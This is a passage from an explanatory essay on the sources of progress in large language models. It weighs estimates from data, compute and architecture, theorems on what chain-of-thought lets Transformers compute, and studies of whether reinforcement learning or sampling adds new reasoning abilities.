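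Estimates based on other comparisons are often lower. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study in which one new dataset improved efficiency tenfold, but most older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another. The benefit of filtering may also shrink with scale. "A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering", which Forethought cites, claims that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all, because a large model has the capacity to learn from poor text as well as good. If so, the 12.0 figure would overstate the value of filtering for the largest models. This argument would not apply to new expert-written examples, which Patel and Han did not test.

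Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, can make data look more efficient than it is. Epoch AI's post gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher. A developer that already has a large model can save a lot of compute this way, but this does not show that anyone could have reached the same performance from scratch with so little.

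### A 600-fold fall in cost

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* combines several of these causes in one case. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Seven years later, Karpathy's nanochat matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. The essay suggests a rough division:

| Cause | Factor | Share by logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Better data | 8 | 33% |
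| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 28% |
| Architecture, optimizer and similar changes | 5 | 25% |
| Code better suited to the hardware | 2.5 | 14% |

Only the total comes from actual prices. The hardware factor has an independent source, and the other three factors are guesses consistent with the total. The table therefore illustrates how ordinary improvements could multiply to 600, but it is not evidence for the factors of 8 or 5.

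The essay also estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have improved efficiency less than tenfold in total, or about 30% a year, not counting the Transformer and good settings for it. This estimate is also informal, and is partly based on an earlier version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues. It agrees reasonably well with the figure of 3.7 that Patel and Han measured for recipes without mixture-of-experts.

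Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. The essay argues that some of this may be double-counting. Suppose a company buys more chips and the share of their capacity it can use drops from 60% to 40%, until its engineers bring it back to 60%. Their fix makes training 1.5 times as efficient, but anyone who has already counted the new chips at 60% use would count that gain twice. However, laboratories know about improvements they have never published, so a higher internal figure could also be partly right.

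### Compute at the frontier

The estimates so far concern how much less compute a given result requires. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) instead examines why the best models improved, using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It relates each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, to its training compute, release period and developer, and attributes whatever these factors don't explain to the individual model.

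They conclude that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance differences at the frontier. From Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, the top score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, after correction for guessing, while training compute grew about 5,000-fold. The table divides this rise in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which suit scores that cannot go above 100%:

| Cause | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
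| Progress shared by all developers | +0.7 |
| Differences between Meta and OpenAI | +0.3 |
| Differences between the individual models | −1.3 |
| Total | +2.5 |

Compute alone accounts for more than GPT-4.5's entire improvement, because the model did worse than expected from its compute, date and developer. The compute figures for GPT-4.5 and other proprietary models are estimates made outside the companies, but scale remained the main driver when Mertens and colleagues left those models out. A comparison of two models is a narrow basis for a general percentage.

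Across all 809 models, compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores, and nearly half of the variation was specific to individual models. Among the major developers' models, those at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th, even after allowing for differences between developers and release periods. The 80% to 90% figure therefore applies only to the best models, which also get the most compute.

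Shared progress made models about 7.5 times as efficient between the first and last of the study's three periods. All of this gain had appeared by the middle period, which ended in June 2024. With only three periods, it isn't clear whether shared progress actually paused after that.

Better methods and data mattered more for small models. Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15% fell about 50-fold from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B. But Nvidia made Minitron by trimming and distilling a larger model, and the comparison excludes the compute used to train that larger model.

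Differences in data may also partly explain the differences between developers. Microsoft's models were estimated to be about 60 times as efficient as those of small developers, slightly behind Nvidia's, which ranked first. Microsoft trained its Phi models heavily on synthetic text resembling textbooks and exercises, which Millidge uses as an example of progress through data. The study counts both datasets and algorithms as company-specific technology, so its estimates don't separate their effects.

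### Comparing the estimates

| Estimate | Period | Baseline | Yardstick | Left out or not separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Earlier models of all designs | Loss on Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank | Data not separated from algorithms; growth of gains with scale |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | LSTM | Loss on web text | Data, tokenizers |
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | GPT-2 recipe and OpenWebText | Ten fairly easy benchmarks | The Transformer, Chinchilla's rule, tokenizers |
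| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | 2018–2026 | Transformer with good settings | Informal reading of other estimates | Data and long-input techniques, which it treats separately |
| Mertens and colleagues | 2022–2025 | Small developers' models from the first period | MMLU-Pro | Reasoning models; data not separated from algorithms |

Averaging or adding the percentages in these studies would be misleading, because they are shares of different totals. A 72% share for the Transformer, a two-thirds share for data and an 80% to 90% share for compute can all be correct. Multiplying the gains is risky too. Of the 3,360 and the 12.0 for data, one is based on loss and the other on benchmark scores, at budgets a thousandfold apart. Multiplying them would give about 40,000, nearly twice the estimate by Ho and colleagues, and would reduce the Transformer's share to 55%.

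None of the estimates measures process improvements on the same basis as other changes. Ho and colleagues excluded chain-of-thought prompting and search, and Mertens and colleagues excluded reasoning models because their data did not include the compute used to write long answers. Combining Epoch AI's tenfold gain for reasoning models with the 3,360-fold gain would give reasoning models a share of about 22%, but that number would mean little, because the tenfold figure includes the effect of extra training and leaves out inference compute. A fair comparison would run models from different years on the same tasks, with and without the same search or sampling methods, and count training and inference compute together for a stated number of answers.

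## Whether new architectures bring new kinds of ability

Compute-equivalent gains leave out cases in which the old method could never have caught up. Some people think such cases are where new designs matter most. Their argument has three steps:

1. Past gains in kind, as opposed to degree, came with changes to what is trained.
2. Changes in process, such as search or longer deliberation, only make a model draw more reliably on what it can already do.
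3. Changes in process alone will therefore not bring new kinds of ability.

Few people state all three steps in this form. Chollet comes close to the conclusion when he says that o3 "proves that architecture is everything". *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes a claim like the second step about reinforcement learning. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* was written by someone who expects a different paradigm to replace language models.

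If "what is trained" means the network's structure, GPT-3 and R1 are counterexamples. GPT-3 learned to add with almost the same design as GPT-2, and R1 learned to reason at length with the same architecture as its base model. If the phrase also covers the learning method, the recipe and the data, the historical claim is much easier to defend, but the conclusion then gives architecture no special role.

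### Breakthroughs in hindsight

People compile lists of breakthroughs after they know which systems succeeded. Researchers change their designs every year, so people can credit almost any jump in ability to a recent design change and leave out the many changes that achieved little. For example, Narang's group at Google retested published Transformer modifications and found that most brought little or no benefit. A fairer test would be to list the design changes first and then count how many led to a new kind of ability.

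Long delays also weaken the historical claim. The LSTM appeared 17 years before it translated well, and the delay for backpropagation was even longer. Both were closer to necessary conditions for a jump than to causes of one.

Some celebrated architecture changes were not necessary for the performance they achieved. An improved LSTM network with attention matched the Transformer at translation, and convolutional networks matched vision transformers on ImageNet. But computing exclusive or did require a change to the network, because a single-layer perceptron provably cannot do it.

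Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI* proposes a rival explanation. It argues that the underlying methods mostly existed by the 1990s, and that each breakthrough let researchers use a new source of data at scale:

| Breakthrough | New source of data |
|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | ImageNet's labelled photographs |
| Transformers, 2017 | Text from the web |
| Training on human preferences, 2022 | People's judgements of what good text is |
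| Reasoning models, 2024 | Programs that check answers |

The essay suggests that another design might have learned from the same text if nobody had invented the Transformer. As evidence, it describes a group that spent about a year adapting a state-space model until it roughly matched a Transformer trained on the same data.

This list has the same problem of hindsight, and its first entry fits poorly because all the entrants in the 2012 ImageNet competition had the same main training set, yet AlexNet won by a wide margin. The copying and recall experiments also found large differences between architectures trained on the same data. It is more defensible to claim that data and design depend on each other. The web was of limited use to language models until developers had a network they could train on so much text at a reasonable cost.

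### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated how suddenly AI might improve, on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. They disagreed partly about architecture. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights into design could let one small project overtake everybody else. He cited human evolution as evidence that modest changes to a design can have very large effects. Human brains are a few times larger than those of chimpanzees and broadly similar in layout, yet humans can do vastly more.

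Hanson thought that a mind's ability comes mostly from its content, a huge stock of knowledge and specialized skills. This content builds up slowly and in many places, so a project with a better architecture would still need what others had learned. He attributed much of the human advantage to culture, which lets people share their discoveries.

Yudkowsky and Hanson returned to the question in October 2017, after DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero. Yudkowsky took the program as evidence for his side because it had a simpler design than its predecessors, used no human games, and within days surpassed what people had learned about Go over many centuries. Hanson replied that Go is a single, well-defined task. He had never denied that a simple system could master some tasks, but he thought general intelligence would need a great many tools.

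AlphaGo Zero is weak evidence about architecture, because search and self-play also accounted for much of its strength. Language models do not fit either forecast well. They depend on an enormous amount of human-written content, as Hanson expected, but one general design learned nearly all of it, with few of the separate specialized tools he had in mind.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates that efficiency has improved less than tenfold since the Transformer. This favours the view that, within a paradigm, researchers quickly get close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow. The opposing view expects a long series of improvements that takes thousands of person-years to find and adds up to orders of magnitude. The essay's author takes the estimate as support for a sudden takeoff after a future paradigm shift, because a new kind of system might get close to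 its full potential soon after its invention. He also expects such a system to need little training data or compute. He doesn't consider the analogy with language models strong evidence, and their history can't show whether such a paradigm exists.

### "The Bitter Lesson"

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, argued that the most effective methods in AI have been general ones that can use more and more computation. In chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, researchers first built human knowledge of the task into their programs. This helped for a while, but as computers became faster, methods with less built-in knowledge eventually overtook these programs.

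Sutton did not claim that architecture is irrelevant, though people often cite the essay as an argument for that view. A general method has to exist before anyone can give it more computation, and some designs use computation much better than others. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM appears to grow with compute, so it is the kind of design Sutton would favour.

Sutton's essay challenges the claim about process more clearly. He named search and learning as two methods that seem to scale without limit. Search is a process improvement, and he gave it the same standing as training. But his examples also come from hindsight, and the essay contains no measurements.

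### What a fixed number of layers can compute

The claim that a process change only draws on existing ability has a mathematical counterpart, and theorists have largely answered it. Suppose that five balls, A to E, lie in a row and a text lists swaps to make:

| Instruction | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| Swap positions 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| Swap positions 2 and 5 | B E C D A |
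| Swap positions 1 and 3 | C E B D A |
| Swap positions 3 and 5 | C E A D B |

Someone who writes down the row after each instruction has only one easy step to do at a time, even if the list contains a thousand swaps. A Transformer that answers at once can't do this, because it processes all the instructions in parallel and each layer passes its results only to the next. A longer text gives it more to process but no more layers.

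The model could combine neighbouring swaps into pairs, then pairs into fours, and so on. A thousand swaps take ten rounds and a million take twenty, but the number of layers stays the same. Theorists believe, but have not proved, that no method avoids this growth in rounds when there are five or more balls.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the range of solvable problems depends on the number of written steps. Earlier work had found that Transformers without such steps can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are problems that a circuit can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, as long as the circuit's size does not grow too fast. With t steps and an input of length n, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that

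TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²)

leaving out some logarithmic factors on the right. TIME(t) is the set of problems that a Turing machine, a standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about t steps, and CoT(t) is the set that some Transformer can solve by writing about t tokens first. If t is a fixed power of n, both ends of the formula are polynomial, so the Transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

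The table combines their results with those in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field:

| Written steps for an input of length n | What some Transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰, under common assumptions |
| About n | The ball problem, and any other task that needs only a fixed amount of memory |
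| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Anything a computer can compute |

Zhiyuan Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2024 for networks that calculate with low precision. According to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), their result shows that writing out steps lets a network with a fixed number of layers solve inherently serial problems that would otherwise need proportionally more layers.

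Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* that even slightly longer chains add power. For example, where n is the length of the input, Transformers that write about n^1.01 steps can solve some problems that no Transformer can solve in about n. Earlier results implied only that n⁹ steps are more powerful than n. The new proof adds meaningless symbols to the input, which makes the same computation shorter relative to the input's length. If n and n^1.01 steps were equally powerful, this padding would imply that n^1.01 and n^1.02 are too. Repeating the argument would eventually imply that n and n⁹ are equally powerful, which the earlier results rule out.

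These theorems undermine the claim that process changes only draw on existing ability. The claim is false if existing ability means what a model can answer at once, because written steps let some fixed networks solve problems that, given the usual conjectures, no network of their kind could answer immediately. If existing ability includes anything the weights could produce with enough written working, the claim is true by definition but rules out little.

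The theorems apply to some process improvements but not others. Voting over a thousand immediate answers adds almost no serial computation, because each answer passes through the same number of layers and can't build on the others. A chain of thought adds a full pass through the network for every token.

An architecture change can remove the same limit, so in this case it can substitute for a change in process. A recurrent network could keep track of the five balls while reading the list, since it updates its state after each instruction. Replacing recurrence with the Transformer allowed parallel training but removed this ability, which a chain of thought restores at inference.

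### What the theorems leave out

A theorem about what Transformers cannot compute applies to every possible setting of the weights, so training cannot overcome the limit. Theorems about what Transformers can compute are weaker, because they show that suitable weights exist but not that gradient descent would find them.

Li and colleagues trained small Transformers on tasks that included combining permutations. Shallow networks did far better when they learned to write the intermediate results than when they learned only the answers. Training can therefore teach a network to solve such tasks step by step when someone supplies the worked steps. It is less clear how often a language model learns a reliable procedure from ordinary text, or from rewards for correct final answers.

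The proofs also use idealized networks. Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions need a modified normalization step and attention that splits its weight equally among the tokens it selects, and they let numerical precision grow slowly with the length of the text. Merrill and Sabharwal note that running a large model for polynomially many steps is probably infeasible in practice.

The limits on immediate answers also concern inputs of unlimited length. A network that could combine pairs of swaps in each layer could handle more swaps in 60 layers than any real prompt contains. A failure on a list of 50 swaps would therefore more likely be due to what the network learned than to the limits the theorem proves.

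### Coverage before and after reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights, so it is not a process improvement. But researchers have also claimed that it only makes a model better at producing answers it could already find. If this is true of reinforcement learning, it seems even more likely to be true of sampling and voting, which leave the weights unchanged.

Yue and colleagues tested the claim by comparing the coverage of models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better when given one attempt per problem, but on most of the mathematics, programming and visual tests, their base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 points ahead of its trained version after 128 attempts.

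The following results are for a 7-billion-weight model at different stages of training. Omni-MATH is a set of olympiad-level problems, and MATH500 is an easier set.

| Training updates | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
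| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Training nearly tripled the model's single-attempt score on Omni-MATH but eventually reduced coverage by 5 points. The model concentrated on approaches that had earned rewards and stopped trying others that occasionally worked. The base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME at least once, while the trained version solved 19, all of which were among the 23.

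The base model did not always do better. Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning methods on the same model. With 256 attempts, three of them matched or slightly beat the base model on Omni-MATH, and all six slightly beat it on MATH500. Most of these differences amount to only a few problems, while the decline during longer training is much clearer.

Lucky guesses can also inflate coverage, because an AIME answer is a whole number below 1,000. To check, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model had valid reasoning for at least 24 of 25 such problems in GSM8K and 5 of 6 in AIME, leaving out one unclear case, so guessing explains little of the result.

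### Sampling in place of training

If reinforcement learning mainly makes good answers more likely, a better sampling method might do the same without training. Karan and Du (2025) tested this idea in *Reasoning with Sampling*, using a method they call power sampling. It raises the probability of each complete answer to a power, usually 4, and rescales the results to add up to 1. This makes likely answers much more likely, without anyone having to check whether an answer is correct.

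A common method called low-temperature sampling does something similar one token at a time, but the two can disagree. Suppose that a model can open with A, which leads to one answer with probability 0.4, or with B, which leads to either of two answers with probability 0.3 each:

| Method | Chance of opening with A |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 40% |
| Low temperature, fourth power | 0.4⁴ / (0.4⁴ + 0.6⁴) = 16% |
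| Power sampling, fourth power | 0.4⁴ / (0.4⁴ + 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁴) = 61% |

Low-temperature sampling favours B because B is the more likely opening. Power sampling favours A because it leads to the single most likely answer.

There are far too many possible answers to calculate these probabilities directly, so Karan and Du approximate them. The model writes a block of 192 tokens, then repeatedly picks a random earlier point and rewrites everything after it. After each rewrite, the program chooses at random between the old and new versions, favouring the more probable one. After ten rewrites, the model moves on to the next block. In their mathematics tests, the method used nearly nine times as many tokens as a single answer.

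The results for one mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, were:

| Method | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | HumanEval (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 27.8% | 32.9% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 35.3% | 51.2% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 38.9% | 57.3% |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5% | 39.9% | 53.7% |

On MATH500, power sampling achieved 87% of the gain from reinforcement learning, and low-temperature sampling achieved 67%. Much of the gain from reinforcement learning on this test therefore came from making the model favor answers it was already likely to give.

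Power sampling's largest lead over reinforcement learning, nearly 60 points, was on HumanEval with a different model, Phi-3.5. But training on mathematics had lowered that model's programming score from 21.3% to 13.4%, so the lead mostly reflects an unsuccessful training run. Speed is now less of an obstacle, since *Power-SMC* (2026) reports similar accuracy from a version that runs 7 to 40 times as fast.

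### Borrowing 4% of the tokens

Power sampling worked much less well on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used a newer model, Qwen3-4B, and allowed it longer answers. On AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, power sampling was no better overall than always choosing the most likely token. It also raised the share of responses that never reached a final answer from 12% to 22%.

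Zhang and colleagues then let the base model write each answer but consulted its trained version at every step. If the two models preferred different next tokens, the answer took the trained model's choice, which happened for about 4% of tokens. They compared this with simpler changes on 120 AIME problems:

| Method | Correct with one attempt | Solved within 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
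| Base model, always starting with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| Base model, with "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5% | 20.8% |
| Base model, borrowing about 4% of tokens | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| Model after reinforcement learning | 19.3% | 40.0% |

Tokens borrowed from the trained model gave the base model about 90% of the gain from training. Making the base model begin with the trained model's usual first word recovered a third of the gain. Inserting "Wait", which the trained model often writes before checking its work, made the base model much worse. Evidently it matters when a model stops to check, and a simple rule for inserting "Wait" did not capture that.

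A small share of tokens can have a large effect, since everything the base model generates afterwards depends on them. Answers that included tokens from the trained model were nearly twice as long as the base model's own. Choosing those tokens may be the skill that training added, even though the base model generated the other 96%.

With 256 attempts, the base model and the trained model each solved about 61% to 62% of the problems, and the combination solved 67.5%. The combination runs two models at every step, and its lead over the base model could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish that reinforcement learning creates lines of reasoning the base model lacked.

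### Evidence for new abilities from longer training

Other researchers think most reinforcement learning runs are too short or too poorly designed to produce new abilities. The best-known example is ProRL, a 2025 study in which Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer than usual. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), they found that the training let the model solve problems it could not solve before, on tasks where it had started out weak, such as puzzles made from letters in a grid.

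*Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports a similar pattern for prolonged training of a model with 1.5 billion weights. Its scores improved by 54.8% on logic puzzles but only 14.7% on mathematics, which its earlier training had covered well. Average scores like these don't show whether the starting model would have solved the same puzzles with more attempts.

*RL Grokking Recipe* addresses this difficulty by using artificial families of problems that require strategies outside the model's earlier training. After staged reinforcement learning, the model solved every problem in one family. This is better evidence of a new ability, though an artificial task with perfectly consistent rules may be easier to learn by trial and error than most real work.

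*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports a position between the two sides, concluding that short training mainly brings out existing ability and that longer training can add modest real improvements. It examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got right only after training, and the untrained model solved all of them within 64 attempts. In another run, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8% over 2,000 more updates after progress seemed to have stopped. GSM8K is easy by current standards, so the 29 problems provide little evidence about difficult ones.

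Much of this dispute depends on how many attempts should count. A language model gives every possible token some probability, so in principle it could produce any correct solution by luck. If training raises the chance of solving a problem from one in a million to one in two, the base model would have had only about a 0.1% chance of solving it in a thousand attempts. In practice the ability would be new, though one could fairly say that the solution was already in the base model. Yue and colleagues accept this point about extremely large numbers of attempts, but reply that their base models succeeded within a practical number.

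The reinforcement learning studies compare models with the same architecture, so their evidence does not show that new abilities need a new one. If reinforcement learning does create new abilities, it does so without a change in architecture. Better training data may help even if reinforcement learning creates none. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on R1's written reasoning solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts they tested. They also note that AlphaGo Zero kept improving through reinforcement learning from a random start. They suspect that language models struggle to do the same because the models have vastly more possible outputs to explore, and most outputs unlike their earlier training are nonsense that earns no reward.

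### Current positions

**Yann LeCun**, who developed the digit reader of 1989, argues that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. He has proposed systems that learn a model of the physical world, predict its future in abstract terms and use those predictions to plan. One of his arguments is that errors accumulate as a language model writes. If each token has a 0.1% chance of introducing an error the model can't recover from, a 1,000-token answer avoids such errors 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer almost never does.

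This calculation assumes that a model can't notice and correct its mistakes, but reasoning models sometimes do. R1-Zero became more accurate during training as its answers grew longer. LeCun's point that text leaves out much of what people learn from seeing and acting is harder to answer, but it is mainly a case for different data and a different training goal. Several networks his group built to test these ideas were vision transformers.

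Ilya Sutskever, a co-author of AlexNet who later co-founded OpenAI, divides recent AI history into an age of research until 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. *The Age of Research Is Overrated. AI Engineering Is Winning* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes Sutskever's view that the field is now returning to research, but "with big computers". His main reason is that models generalize much worse than people, who can learn a skill such as driving with relatively little practice. More of the same training may therefore not be enough.

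Rodriguez replies that nearly all the leading models of 2026 still contain a Transformer, often with mixture-of-experts, and that their main improvements come from data, reinforcement learning, tools, memory and checking. This fairly describes where recent gains came from, but it can't show how far the same approach will go. The two views are compatible, since Sutskever's research could produce a better learning method for the same kind of network.

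François Chollet argues that ordinary training teaches a network patterns that work in familiar situations, whereas intelligence is the ability to deal efficiently with unfamiliar ones. He favours systems that build a new program for each problem, using a neural network to guide the search for that program. His best evidence that the older language models lacked something is that people can learn to solve an ARC puzzle from two or three examples.

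Language models have since done very well on Chollet's tests, including the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3. He can reply that the models improved by adapting to each problem as they worked on it, which is roughly what he had asked for. But many of those gains came from training and process improvements, with no known change to the network's structure. If "architecture" includes all of these improvements, his claim that architecture is everything becomes hard to test.

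**Leopold Aschenbrenner**, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the present approach is enough. He extended the trends in compute and efficiency, and added gains from what he called "unhobbling", such as letting models use chains of thought and tools and work longer on a task. His best reason is that models kept overcoming supposed limits without a replacement for the Transformer.

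However, we cannot tell from a trend where it will end. Many of the tests on which models have improved fastest also have answers that a program can check, which suits both reinforcement learning and repeated sampling. Progress on work that takes months to judge, or that requires learning continuously on the job, would be much stronger evidence that the present design is sufficient.
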